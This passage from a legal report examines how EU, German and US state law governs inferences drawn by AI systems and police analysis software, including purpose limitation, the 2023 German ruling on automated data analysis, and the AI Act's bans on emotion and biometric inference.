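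If the provider stores the conclusion in a note, the question again is whether the note has its own purpose or inherits the purpose of the message. The two options differ less if the compatibility test applies when the provider writes the note, because writing it for an incompatible purpose would already be an incompatible use of the message.

They still diverge over time, because a series of compatible steps can end in a purpose that is incompatible with the first. Suppose the provider writes the note to tailor later replies, then uses it to give career advice, and then uses that advice to match users with employers. Starting from drafting the email, each purpose is fairly close to the one before and arguably compatible with it, but matching a sick nurse with employers has nothing to do with the email she asked for. Only comparing every use with the original purpose would stop this drift.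 The CJEU has not ruled on the point.

#### What this means for Alice

The most realistic use of the note is inside the assistant, where the provider keeps it so that future answers take account of her health. The link with the original purpose is reasonable, and she already has a relationship with the provider. But the data concern her health, and the note could lead the assistant to steer her away from a senior post. A page where she could read and delete such notes would be a useful safeguard. A regulator could decide either way on whether this use is compatible with the original purpose.

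Even if the new purpose were compatible, the provider would still need one of the ten exceptions to the separate ban on processing health data. The most likely is explicit consent, but a user who types "I'm off sick" into a chat box has not explicitly consented to the provider keeping a health record.

The provider may also be able to avoid the compatibility test by announcing at the start that it remembers users' details in order to personalise its answers. Personalisation is then an original purpose, so there is no earlier purpose to compare it with. But the purpose has to be specific, and the Article 29 Working Party thought that "improving users' experience" was too vague. The provider also needs a legal basis. In the Meta case, the company argued that it had to personalise content to fulfil its contract with users. The CJEU said that this argument works only if the processing is objectively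 indispensable to the service, and doubted that personalisation was indispensable to a social network. A provider could argue more convincingly that remembering the earlier conversation is part of what an assistant does, but it would struggle to say the same of a permanent note on a user's chronic illness.

### The right to reasonable inferences

Before most of the rulings above, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* that the law focused on the wrong stage, giving people some control over how companies collected and processed their data but very little over how companies evaluated them. They called inferences "economy class" personal data because the rights to see, correct, delete, transfer or object to data were all weaker for inferences.

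They blamed this partly on the CJEU. In *YS* and *Nowak*, the judges confined data protection law to checking that the inputs were legitimate, and left complaints about the resulting evaluation to other laws. Nowak could see his examiner's comments, but he could not use the right to correct data to change a wrong answer or get a better mark. To challenge the mark, he had to use the exam board's appeals procedure. That works for exams, but there is no appeals procedure for a supermarket's predictions about which customers are pregnant.

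Wachter and Mittelstadt therefore proposed a new right that would apply to "high-risk inferences". An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages a reputation, or if it is hard to verify and somebody uses it for an important decision, such as one about a loan or a job. A controller that wants an algorithm to draw such inferences would have to justify them beforehand, on three points:

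1. Why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference.
2. Why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question.
3. Whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

The second point resembles purpose limitation, but it requires the controller to justify the conclusion as well as the use of the inputs. It would cover a company that declares a broad purpose at the start and then infers whatever it likes in pursuit of it, a case the compatibility test handles badly. The third point concerns the model's reliability, which purpose limitation does not address. Suppose a lender wants to turn down people whom a model flags as chronically ill, but only a third of those flagged are ill. The lender would have to disclose how reliable the model is, and could hardly call the refusals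 reasonable. A pharmacy that used the same model to decide who gets a vaccination leaflet might well pass, since a mistake would waste only a few seconds of someone's time.

#### Objections

Companies can object that a proper justification would reveal how their models work. Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge this difficulty, because they think the EU directive protecting trade secrets may cover models and even the inferences themselves. A company might then claim that its inference that Alice is ill is a trade secret. The proposal would also have to fit with intellectual property law and with the freedom to conduct a business under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Justifying every new model would burden a small insurer more than a large one, which could spread the cost.

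Other people's rights are a more basic difficulty. Any conclusion about Alice is also somebody else's thought, opinion or product, and a journalist or biographer could hardly work without drawing unwelcome conclusions. The *Nowak* judges recognised this when they held that the examiner's comments were the examiner's personal data as well as the candidate's. Wachter and Mittelstadt reduce the problem by limiting the duty to inferences that algorithms draw, so it would not cover Dan's own conclusions about Alice's sick days. It would still cover a newspaper that uses a language model to go through leaked documents, unless the exemptions for journalism applied.

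It is also unclear who decides what is "normatively acceptable". The company would first judge itself, as it does under the compatibility test, and a regulator would then have to find a standard for overruling it. Nissenbaum's contextual norms could provide one in areas where norms are settled, such as healthcare, but not for new kinds of inference that have no norms yet.

The proposal also fits poorly with general-purpose models. Wachter and Mittelstadt had in mind a controller that sets out to make a particular prediction, such as a credit score, and can describe it beforehand. The provider of Alice's assistant can't do that. It could justify types of inference, such as inferring occupation to pitch an answer at a suitable level, and promise not to store any others, but the proposed right would then become something like a rule about storage and use.

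#### What later rulings have answered

Wachter and Mittelstadt complained that the legal status of inferences was uncertain. The credit agency case largely resolves this, and *EDPS v SRB* confirms that information needs only one link to a person, through its content, purpose or effect. Wachter and Mittelstadt also found the protection against sensitive inferences insufficient, and asked whether it should depend on the controller's intention or on the reliability of the inference. *OT*, Meta and *Lindenapotheke* resolve that question very clearly, and perhaps too strongly, in favour of the individual.

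Two rulings on credit scores address part of their complaint about decisions. The GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect somebody. Lenders used to say that the credit agency only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), named after Germany's main credit agency, the CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to an assistant provider that passed a health note to Alice's hospital, if the hospital then took her off the promotion list more or less automatically.

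In the other case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the agency had used her data to reach its result. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how the result would have changed with different data might be. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the secret against her rights. A company can therefore no longer refuse to explain simply by claiming a trade secret.

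The CJEU has not gone further than this. A company may have to explain how it reached a conclusion, and *Lindenapotheke* may mean that it needed consent to reach it, but neither requirement obliges it to show that the conclusion is relevant or well founded. The GDPR does require personal data to be accurate, but in *Nowak* the court measured accuracy against the purpose of the data. Nowak's exam script was accurate because it correctly recorded what he knew, mistakes included. A company could similarly argue that "70% likely to be chronically ill" accurately records what its model calculated, whether or not Alice is ill. No court has yet ruled on that argument.

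### The Digital Omnibus

The member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposals, on 21 October 2026. They kept the definition of personal data but added a rule that follows *EDPS v SRB*. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), a new Article 25a would mean that coded data are not personal data for a third party that can't identify the people behind them. If that party passed the data to somebody who could, the data protection rules would apply again. Firms that process data on another's behalf would always stay under the GDPR. An AI developer could therefore buy coded records and treat them as anonymous if it had no realistic means of identifying anyone, but that is harder for an AI developer to claim than for most companies.

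The part most relevant to inference is a new exception to the ban on processing special category data. Developers collect enormous amounts of text, and some sensitive data end up in it unintentionally. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft, would allow developers to process these data if they take measures to avoid collecting them and remove any they find in their training data or models. If removal would take disproportionate effort, developers must protect the data from "being used to produce outputs" and from disclosure to third parties. Cornelißen describes much the same arrangement in the October text, under which developers must delete the data or, where deletion is technically impossible, keep them out of outputs.

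The exception therefore limits outputs, but only those that draw on the leftover data. Suppose a local newspaper reported that Alice, the nurse of the year, had returned to work after treatment for cancer, and the article ended up in a model's training text. A developer that found it there would have to delete it or stop the model from using it in answers about her. If the duty were only to keep the data from *appearing* in outputs, the model could still rely on the article, without repeating it, when it assessed Alice's fitness for a job. A duty to keep the data from being *used to produce* outputs would prevent that too. The February draft has this broader wording, and so does the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised draft from May, whose preamble also rules out processing the leftover data "for other purposes".

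None of this would stop a model from working out Alice's illness from her own messages, because it does that with general knowledge, which is not leftover data about any particular person. The exception also would not give the provider a right to process the messages. The preamble of the May draft stated that the exception does not cover sensitive data that a provider collects through prompts, as Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* also reported. Under that draft, the provider would still need explicit consent or another existing exception, as it does today.

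The exception is also hard to reconcile with *OT*. The May draft describes the leftover sensitive data as "incidental and residual". But if sensitive data include everything from which somebody could deduce a sensitive fact, then much of an ordinary training set is sensitive, and the developer could neither avoid collecting it nor remove it. The February draft added exceptions to the ban but kept the wording on which *OT* rests, so the conflict would remain. Developers will probably read the exception as covering only plainly sensitive items, such as a diagnosis next to a name, unless a court rules otherwise.

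For inferences that aren't sensitive, such as the conclusion that Alice is a nurse, the more important change is Article 88bis, which says that companies may rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when they develop or operate AI. Governments changed their minds about it more than once. In September, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reported that a new draft reinstated the provision. Cornelißen writes that a company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, because the legal basis itself requires this, and that those people could object. But noyb thinks the text would in effect decide the balance in the company's favour in advance, even for data that people entered decades ago. Either way, a provider that relied on Article 88bis to build profiles from old emails would still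 have to pass the compatibility test, which is separate from the need for a legal basis, unless lawmakers change that too.

Parliament has not yet agreed its position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected it in February 2027, after which Parliament, the member states and the European Commission can start negotiating the final text. On 6 October, Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in Parliament as still far apart, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counted more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' common position, although noyb names Germany among its supporters. Cornelißen writes that Germany mainly objected that the text did too little to protect trade secrets.

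## What happened when a constitutional court applied purpose limitation to automated analysis?

The CJEU has not said whether purpose limitation applies to drawing new conclusions from old data. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a closely related question on 16 February 2023, in a case about police software. It held that purpose limitation remains a minimum requirement but may not be enough when conclusions are drawn by computer. The court applied the German constitution, not the GDPR, which does not cover police work against crime.

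### The software and the files behind it

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) concerned laws in two German states, Hesse and Hamburg. In 2017 Hesse bought Gotham, a data analysis platform from the American company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. A year later the state parliament passed a provision to cover what the police were already doing. It let them link previously separate databases and search across them for connections between people, groups, objects and events. Hamburg passed a very similar provision in 2019 but had never used it.

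In its explanation of the bill, Hesse argued that signs of a coming crime could go unnoticed because each police system had its own users, types of data and permitted purposes. It mentioned the NSU, a neo-Nazi group whose murders across Germany had exposed how badly authorities shared information. Hesse therefore wanted the software partly to overcome divisions between these systems that purpose limitation had helped to create.

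hessenDATA automatically took in data from a law enforcement database, a database of preventive data for future investigations, and a case management system covering all proceedings. Officers could also analyse phone connection data, the contents of seized phones and internal police messages. The platform had no direct link to the internet. It did not automatically take in data from other states or countries, but officers could request them. At the hearing in December 2022, Hesse's interior ministry said that 2,099 people had access and that the police used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year. They used it to avert a danger in 2,000 of these cases and as a precaution against serious crimes in the other 12,000.

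The case management system was the largest worry, because it records almost everything the police deal with, including traffic accidents. If Alice saw a crash on her way to the ward and gave an officer her phone number, the system would have a record of her. The ministry told the judges that nobody in the system was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because having a record there made a person involved.

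### Old purposes and new ones

The judges began from the right to informational self-determination, which the court had recognised in the 1983 census case. Automated analysis interferes with that right for everyone whose data it processes, including people it never flags. The state can justify the interference if a statute allows it for a legitimate aim and it is proportionate to that aim. The judges accepted that preventing serious crime is a legitimate aim, and that the software could find things that milder methods could not find as well. Most of the judgment is therefore about proportionality, starting with purpose limitation.

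The police may reuse data within the original purpose, which means that the same authority uses the data for the same task, to protect the same interests (such as life or property) and against the same offences. Within those limits, officers can treat old data as a lead in a new investigation without showing again the degree of suspicion they needed to collect them. The exceptions are data from bugged homes and hacked devices. This surveillance is so intrusive that each new use of the data requires a danger comparable to the one that justified collecting them.

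For a changed purpose, the judges applied a test called hypothetical recollection, in which "recollection" means collecting again. A statute may let the police use data for a new purpose only if the constitution would allow them to collect it again for that purpose by comparably intrusive means. Suppose officers tap a phone to stop a murder, and the recordings also reveal a planned bombing and some shoplifting. A statute may let the officers use the recordings to stop the bombing, which would justify a tap, but not to catch the shoplifter, which would not.

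The test is strict about how serious the new purpose must be, but less strict about evidence. Officers need information that gives them a specific basis for investigating further, but not the level of suspicion that a new tap would require. The judges always count it as a change of purpose when one authority analyses data that another collected. The police therefore have to label data with its origin so that it is clear which rules apply.

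Hypothetical recollection protects data according to how intrusively they were collected. This makes sense for a phone tap, but it gives little protection to Alice's phone number, which an officer got by asking. The requirement of a specific basis for investigation might have protected her better. But when the judges asked how the police checked this for case management data, the ministry answered that one could never rule out that a piece of data might help to prevent a crime, which would mean that every record meets the requirement.

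### Why purpose limitation could fall short

The judges then held that automated analysis can be an interference separate from the reuse of the data, and that it needs its own justification. Officers commonly combine what they know from different sources, but the software can also produce information about a person that was otherwise out of reach. It can fill gaps in what the police know about someone by using data about the people around them and an algorithm's assumptions about those relationships. It may rely on mere correlations, and the result can come close to a full profile.

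The Federal Constitutional Court attributed the shortfall to the rule's history. Purpose limitation dates from a time when people did most of the reviewing and linking of personal data, so how much they could deduce depended on how much work they could do. The software is meant to remove that constraint. The judges considered this a legitimate aim, but it also removes a protection that nobody had needed to write into law. The software makes it possible to compile profiles of people's movements, behaviour and relationships that no officer could have compiled by hand or with simple automatic checks.

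This goes beyond the 1983 judgment, which had relied on a precisely defined purpose to limit what combined data can reveal. Forty years later, the court found that an analysis can be disproportionate even when its permitted purposes are legitimate. This reasoning fits the research on language models well. The models that Staab and colleagues tested mostly drew conclusions that careful readers could also draw, but fast enough to make investigating everyone practical.

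### What the judges would limit instead

The judges did not set one standard for all automated analysis, because it can be anything from a simple lookup to a complete profile. Legislators can make an analysis less intrusive by restricting its data and methods, and the less intrusive it is, the less strict the conditions for police use have to be.

| What the analysis can do under the statute | What the police need in order to use it |
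|---|---|
| Reveal no more about people's lives than officers could realistically find out without automation, or only identify dangerous places | Compliance with purpose limitation may be enough |
| Interfere less seriously with people's rights | Either an identifiable danger to interests of considerable weight, or a purpose of protecting particularly weighty interests, such as life |
| Interfere seriously, for example by building precise profiles of movements or relationships | Both an identifiable danger and a particularly weighty interest |

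An identifiable danger requires specific facts indicating what kind of incident might happen, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and who is likely to be involved. General experience of how criminals behave is not enough.

The judges suggested many ways a statute could restrict the data. It could leave out biometric data, social media, or records from intelligence services and other authorities. It could cover only suspects and their close contacts, which would exclude Alice's accident report. It could also set deadlines for deletion, or require officers to add files by hand for each analysis.

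How a search method is judged depends largely on where the search starts. Officers who enter a suspect's name and look for matches are doing roughly what they have always done. In an open-ended search, which has no such starting point, the software looks for statistical oddities in the data, links them to other records, and may produce suspicions that nobody had any reason to look for. The judges barred searches of large amounts of personal data for unknown patterns unless the police have specific grounds in the individual case or rules limit the methods they may use.

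The seriousness of the interference also depends on the kind of result. A search for dangerous street corners is less serious than one that produces information about individuals, and a search is particularly serious if a machine rates how dangerous somebody is. The interference is less serious if there are conditions on how officers use a new finding. It is also less serious if a comparison takes seconds and the police do nothing further with people who don't match. The restrictions therefore apply to drawing, storing and using an inference as well as to the data behind it.

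#### Self-learning systems

The judges were most cautious about self-learning systems, their term for AI. Besides applying the profiles that experienced officers use, such a system refines them or creates new ones, and its workings can move so far from what its programmers wrote that people can no longer check them. If nobody can find the errors, neither courts nor data protection officers can correct them. The judges also worried about discrimination, and about private or foreign suppliers whose software might let outsiders manipulate or read police data unnoticed.

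The court required special procedural safeguards for AI in police work rather than banning it, but did not specify the safeguards. To allow analysis before there is an identifiable danger, a statute must explicitly rule out self-learning systems.

Both states argued that their software was much more modest than this. Hamburg had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" in its statute to signal that no intelligent algorithm would evaluate anyone, but the judges saw no real difference between the words. They measured the interference by what the statute permitted, not by what the police did or what the technology could do at the time. This proved sensible, given how much language models have improved since.

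### The outcome and the open questions

Both provisions placed almost no limits on data or methods, so the court applied the strictest standard, and both failed it. Hesse's police said they used the precautionary power only when they suspected a serious crime had already been committed and expected similar ones to follow. But for some types of crime they simply assumed that more would follow, and none of this practice was written into the statute.

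The judges declared Hamburg's provision void. They let Hesse, which was already using its own provision every day, continue until 30 September 2023 at the latest under tighter conditions. The Federal Constitutional Court's press summary, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), attributes this temporary arrangement to the software's importance for police work. During that time, officers had to suspect a particularly serious crime, expect similar crimes that would endanger life or the security of the state, and explain in writing why the data they used were suitable. They could not use information from phone taps, undercover investigators or similarly intrusive sources.

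The judges did not decide whether the police had observed purpose limitation. They dismissed that part of the complaint, ruling that the complainants had not shown in enough detail how a violation might have occurred. For the same reason, they did not decide whether the safeguards were adequate for AI, whether people had adequate ways to find out about an analysis and challenge it, or whether the separate power to avert dangers went too far. That power, which accounted for about 2,000 cases a year in Hesse, stayed in force.

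The evidence at the hearing suggests that the rule had little effect. Everyone agreed that officers were not labelling data by origin, although both states had laws requiring it, and that the case management system did not allow labelling. Hamburg's lawyer argued that the state's provision could be a complete exemption from purpose limitation. The judges did not consider this an unreasonable reading of the statute, since it is difficult to check every piece of data in software designed to pool it all. A single request for all the phones connected to a mobile mast yields about 100,000 pieces of data, by the federal data protection officer's estimate, and nobody is going to check the purpose of each one.

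### New laws and new complaints

*Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of federal and state legislation after the judgment. As in almost three dozen earlier rulings on the information powers of the security services, the judges had asked for corrections without rejecting automated analysis as such. This encouraged both critics and police.

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil rights organisation that had supported the original complaints, thinks the legal changes are inadequate. According to its *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, Hesse's amended law of 2023 still leaves essential rules to the police. In June 2024 the lawyer who had represented the original complainants in Hesse filed a new complaint for six people, and Singelnstein (2024), in *Verfassungsbeschwerde*, challenged several of the new provision's grounds for analysis. The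 court has asked for outside opinions. Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026), in *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, argued that the law is vague about methods and that the software is hard to audit. Hesse's licence for the software is due to expire in 2027, according to ntv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026).

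Bavaria's police used VeRA, their version of Gotham, for at least a year without any legal basis, according to GFF's *Black box Palantir*. After data protection officers complained, the state created a legal basis in Article 61a of its police act. GFF objects that officers can use the software before any danger exists. Its eight complainants include a defence lawyer and members of a football supporters' group, who might well appear in police files without having done anything wrong. GFF's complaint (2025) also relied on the requirement that statutes be clear and specific.

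In North Rhine-Westphalia, GFF (2022) had challenged a provision that allowed the police to merge, match and analyse data automatically, and complained of poor oversight and weak rules on deletion. The state rewrote the law extensively in late 2025, and in February 2026 the court declined to hear the complaint. The decision is of little help in judging the new version, because the complaint concerned the old one. The police there may still use Gotham.

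In 2025, Baden-Württemberg drafted an act to introduce automated analysis. The state last amended its police act on 18 November that year, according to a comparison of police laws by TU Chemnitz.

The federal government wants similar powers. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026), a government bill, would allow automated analysis across separate criminal proceedings. According to another 2026 paper published by the Bundestag, the government's drafts would also let the authorities train AI models on personal data. The same paper notes that in October 2024 the constitutional court found serious defects in purpose limitation in the law governing the Federal Criminal Police Office. A police law can therefore still fail on purpose limitation, although the court decided the 2023 case on another ground.

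Several German lawyers and researchers criticized the new laws on the legal site Verfassungsblog in August and September 2026. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, can't understand why legislators make so little use of the restrictions the judges offered, especially limits on which databases can be used. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, thinks the federal drafts do nothing to stop officers from searching all the data to find a single item. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that merging the databases is already a serious interference before anyone runs a search, because it puts victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool. On this view, the lack of a threshold and a time limit for storage is enough to make the laws unconstitutional. The judges have not yet ruled on this argument, which would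 significantly extend a judgment that mostly concerned the analysis. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, also regards many of the constitutional limits as unsettled, and points out that such tools will generally count as high-risk AI under the EU's AI Act.

#### The police case

Police have a reasonable case too, and the judges accepted much of it. Hesse argued that officers investigating terrorism and organised crime face growing amounts of data in many formats, which they can't search by conventional means in the time available. Dirk Peglow, head of the detectives' union BDK, has urged state interior ministers to act as quickly as possible to pass laws that meet the constitutional requirements. He complains that officers are working as they did 20 years ago while crime moves online.

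Esposito and Egbert (2026), in *Palantir und digitale Souveränität*, explain why a ready-made platform appeals to police forces whose computer systems have grown piecemeal, and warn that it can make them dependent on one supplier. Supporters credit the software with helping to solve murders and child abuse cases, and the court does not dispute that it is useful. But the count of 14,000 cases a year measures how often officers used it, not how often it changed the outcome. A figure for crimes prevented would make the argument much easier to assess.

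### From police forces to companies

The judgment does not bind companies directly. German constitutional rights restrict the state, and affect private parties mainly through the way courts interpret ordinary law. Much of the judgment also depends on the fact that police can search homes and arrest people, and that nobody can refuse to deal with them. It would make no sense to require an identifiable danger to life before an AI assistant may draw a conclusion about a user.

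The argument about human effort applies much better to companies, because it doesn't depend on who does the analysis. Companies' customers also relied on employees not having time to read everything. The GDPR has no exact equivalent of a separate interference. Its compatibility test considers the new use of Alice's messages and the consequences for her, but it does not require a company to justify the depth of the analysis itself. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed duty to justify high-risk inferences in advance would come closest to filling that gap.

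The judges' comparison with unautomated work could also help to decide which of an assistant's inferences need their own justification. A human secretary drafting Alice's email would notice that she is wary of Dan, so it is enough to limit the use of that inference to the purpose of the message. A person who read a year of her chats might also work out that she has a chronic illness. But the judges asked what an authority could *realistically* find out, and no provider would realistically employ people to read every user's chats for signs of illness, so that analysis would need its own justification. The comparison is also more stable than Hanin's test of predictability, because what an organisation can do without automation stays roughly the same as models improve.

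Hypothetical recollection is less useful for restricting companies. Police need strong grounds to tap a phone, so asking whether they could lawfully do it again for the new purpose limits them. A shop needs hardly any grounds to ask what a customer would like to buy, so it would easily pass the test for the purchase records that reveal a pregnancy. A stricter rule would ask whether the company could lawfully collect the *conclusion* from the customer for the new purpose, but the judges did not apply that rule. For health data, the answer would usually depend on whether the customer had given explicit consent, which the GDPR already requires in most such cases.

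The division between police and companies is also less clear than it looks, because the police in Hesse ran their analysis on a company's software. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026) argue in *A New Operating System of the State* that private platforms can gradually erode purpose limitation when they shape what a government knows. A company that supplies such software has to build it around limits written for the police. No legislature has written comparable limits on data and methods for that company's other customers or for the provider of Alice's assistant.

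Such rules would be hard to write for a general-purpose assistant. The judges expected a statute to say which databases the police may link and which kinds of search they may run. Alice's assistant takes whatever its users type, and it works by finding statistical patterns in language. A ban on self-learning systems, which the judges required for police analysis without an identifiable danger, would exclude the assistant.

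## Can a rule attach to the inference or the model instead of the data?

The rules in the earlier sections mostly depend on who collected the data, why, and what that purpose permits later. Lawmakers can also ban or restrict a particular inference, or give the trained model a purpose and hold everyone who later uses the model to it. The EU, California and Colorado have each enacted a version of the first idea. The second is a proposal by two German researchers, although AI companies already do something like it in their terms of use.

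### Two inferences the EU bans

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans several practices, including two kinds of inference about people. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that "infer emotions" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data, such as their faces or voices, to infer their race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Both bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and cover selling such systems as well as using them. Neither has an exception for consent, so an employer can't avoid them by getting staff to agree.

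The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets the bans, though only the CJEU's interpretation is binding. "Workplace" includes shops, mobile work sites and video calls, and the ban on inferring emotions there protects employees, volunteers, trainees and job applicants. "Emotion" is also broad, so a vendor can't avoid the ban by calling its finding an "angry attitude". Physical states such as pain and tiredness don't count as emotions, so a system may warn a pilot who is getting sleepy. Detecting an expression is also allowed if no emotion is inferred from it. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, but it may not use software to conclude that they are happy.

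In one of the guidelines' main examples, a call centre may not track its employees' anger through their voices, but it may track its customers' anger, for instance to help employees deal with angry customers. It may also analyse employees' voices for their own training, as long as the results don't reach the human resources department or affect anyone's promotion. Article 5(1)(f) bans drawing an inference, and even selling the tool for it, but this reading turns part of the ban into a rule about using and sharing the inference.

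The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers only certified medical devices, and an employer may not run a system to detect burnout or depression among staff, even to help them. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not protecting property against theft. An employer may measure anxiety or loss of concentration in people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals, but may not use those data for any other purpose, such as judging their performance. This is stricter than purpose limitation under the GDPR because there is no compatibility test that could permit further use.

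The guidelines make the emotion ban much narrower in one respect. Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data, but another article defines "emotion recognition systems" as working from biometric data, and the European Commission applies that limit to the ban for consistency. The ban therefore covers software that infers emotions from the rhythm of somebody's typing, but not software that infers them from the content of written text.

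Suppose Alice's hospital supplies her assistant. The ban applies if the assistant concludes that she is anxious about Dan from her keystrokes, or from her voice when she dictates the message, but not if it reaches the same conclusion from the words of the message. So the rule prohibits an inference, but whether it applies still depends on the data. Staab and colleagues' models worked only from written comments, so neither ban would cover anything they inferred.

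The AI Act's preamble gives two reasons for the emotion ban. The first is that emotional expression varies so much between cultures, between situations and even within one person that the science behind these systems is doubtful, which is the validity problem Engelmann and Nissenbaum describe. The second is that employees and students are in a weak position to refuse. The second reason is stronger, because better models could weaken the first, and the first applies equally to systems that read customers' moods, which the law allows.

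The biometric ban in Article 5(1)(g) also depends on the source data. The guidelines exclude sorting people by their clothes or accessories, such as headscarves and crosses, and by their social media activity. The ban covers a model that guesses political opinions from a face, but not one that guesses them from Facebook Likes, as Kosinski's did. A partner's published name, which made the Lithuanian declarations in *OT* sensitive data, isn't biometric either. The list of traits in the ban doesn't include health.

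The ban doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, including for law enforcement. The preamble gives the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour. The definition of biometric categorisation also excludes features that are purely ancillary to another commercial service and technically necessary to it, such as a filter that lets online shoppers preview a product on their own face.

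#### Changes in 2026 and enforcement

Regulation 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes it as the AI strand of the Digital Omnibus package. The GDPR changes are separate and still under negotiation. The regulation bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the starting date. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

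The amendment did not loosen the two inference bans and, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, rolled back nothing already in force. It postponed the duties for many high-risk systems by 16 months. Emotion recognition outside work and education is on the high-risk list, so a shop that uses AI to infer its customers' moods has until December 2027 to comply.

Enforcement is at an early stage. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, supervises the emotion ban, and the data protection authority supervises the biometric one, according to the agency's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. Its *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) reports that the agency finished its first inspections for banned AI practices in September 2026, 19 months after the bans took effect.

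In 2022, before the AI Act, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints under the GDPR for using software that estimated emotions in recorded customer calls. The AI Act's ban on emotion inference does not cover customers, so a general rule on data can sometimes apply to an inference that a specific ban misses.

### California and Colorado

American states have mostly restricted sensitive inferences without banning them. The California Consumer Privacy Act defines inference as deriving information, assumptions or conclusions from facts, evidence or another source. It counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or abilities. Since 2023, Californians have also been able to tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive personal information roughly to what the service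 requires. Sensitive information includes health data, religion and precise location.

That right doesn't cover sensitive information that a business collects or processes "without the purpose of inferring characteristics" about the person. The state's regulations give the example of a website where people can search for articles about their health condition. The site may use what they type to run the search without offering them the right to limit, as long as it doesn't infer characteristics about them.

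Under this rule, Alice's provider could read "off sick" to draft her email, but she could object if it searched her messages to build a health profile. The rule depends on the company's aim, whereas in the CJEU's Meta case it didn't matter whether the company was trying to find out anything sensitive. California's version has an advantage over the European one because it spares the grocer who delivers bananas to a kidney patient. But a business knows its own aims far better than a regulator does. The rule also misses inferences that nobody set out to make. A system that a publisher builds only to keep people reading may learn to show kidney-diet recipes to people with kidney disease, and the publisher could truthfully say that it never set out to infer anyone's health.

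In March 2022 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a formal opinion that people can see the inferences a business has generated about them internally, if the business uses those inferences to build a profile. This holds even when the business drew them from public records that the law doesn't count as personal information. The business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets such as its algorithm, but if it withholds the inference itself as a trade secret, it has to prove the claim. So in California one right covers the use of data to draw inferences and another covers the stored inferences, and both depend on the consumer acting first.

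In the best-known enforcement case, Healthline, a health information website, agreed in July 2025 to pay $1.55 million to settle claims by the attorney general. Among other things, it had given advertising companies the titles of articles people were reading, some of which suggested that the reader had just received a serious diagnosis. The attorney general alleged that this breached the law's purpose limitation principle. Healthline didn't have to infer that any reader was ill, because the recipients could infer it from the titles. The attorney general relied on an ordinary rule about data, and the exemption for processing without the purpose of inferring played no prominent part.

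Colorado's rules, in force since July 2023, deal with inferences most directly. A "sensitive data inference" is one that a company makes from personal data, alone or in combination with other data, and uses to indicate someone's race or ethnic origin, religion, health, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship. The rules give the example of location data showing that somebody visited a mosque. The data become sensitive when a company uses them to infer the person's religion. The company then needs consent, unless it meets all of these conditions:

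- The person is over 13, and the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer in that context.
- The company deletes the data and the inference within 24 hours.
- It doesn't share them with anyone, including its own contractors.
- It doesn't use them for any purpose other than the one it disclosed.

These conditions apply to all four stages of an inference. They also distinguish fairly well between the two things Alice's assistant might do. Noticing her illness to get one email right would be obvious to her, and the provider could delete the result the same day. The provider would need her consent to keep a note for months saying that she is often ill. The ban on sharing is stricter than it looks, because a provider that rents its computers from a cloud company would probably break it even for the single email.

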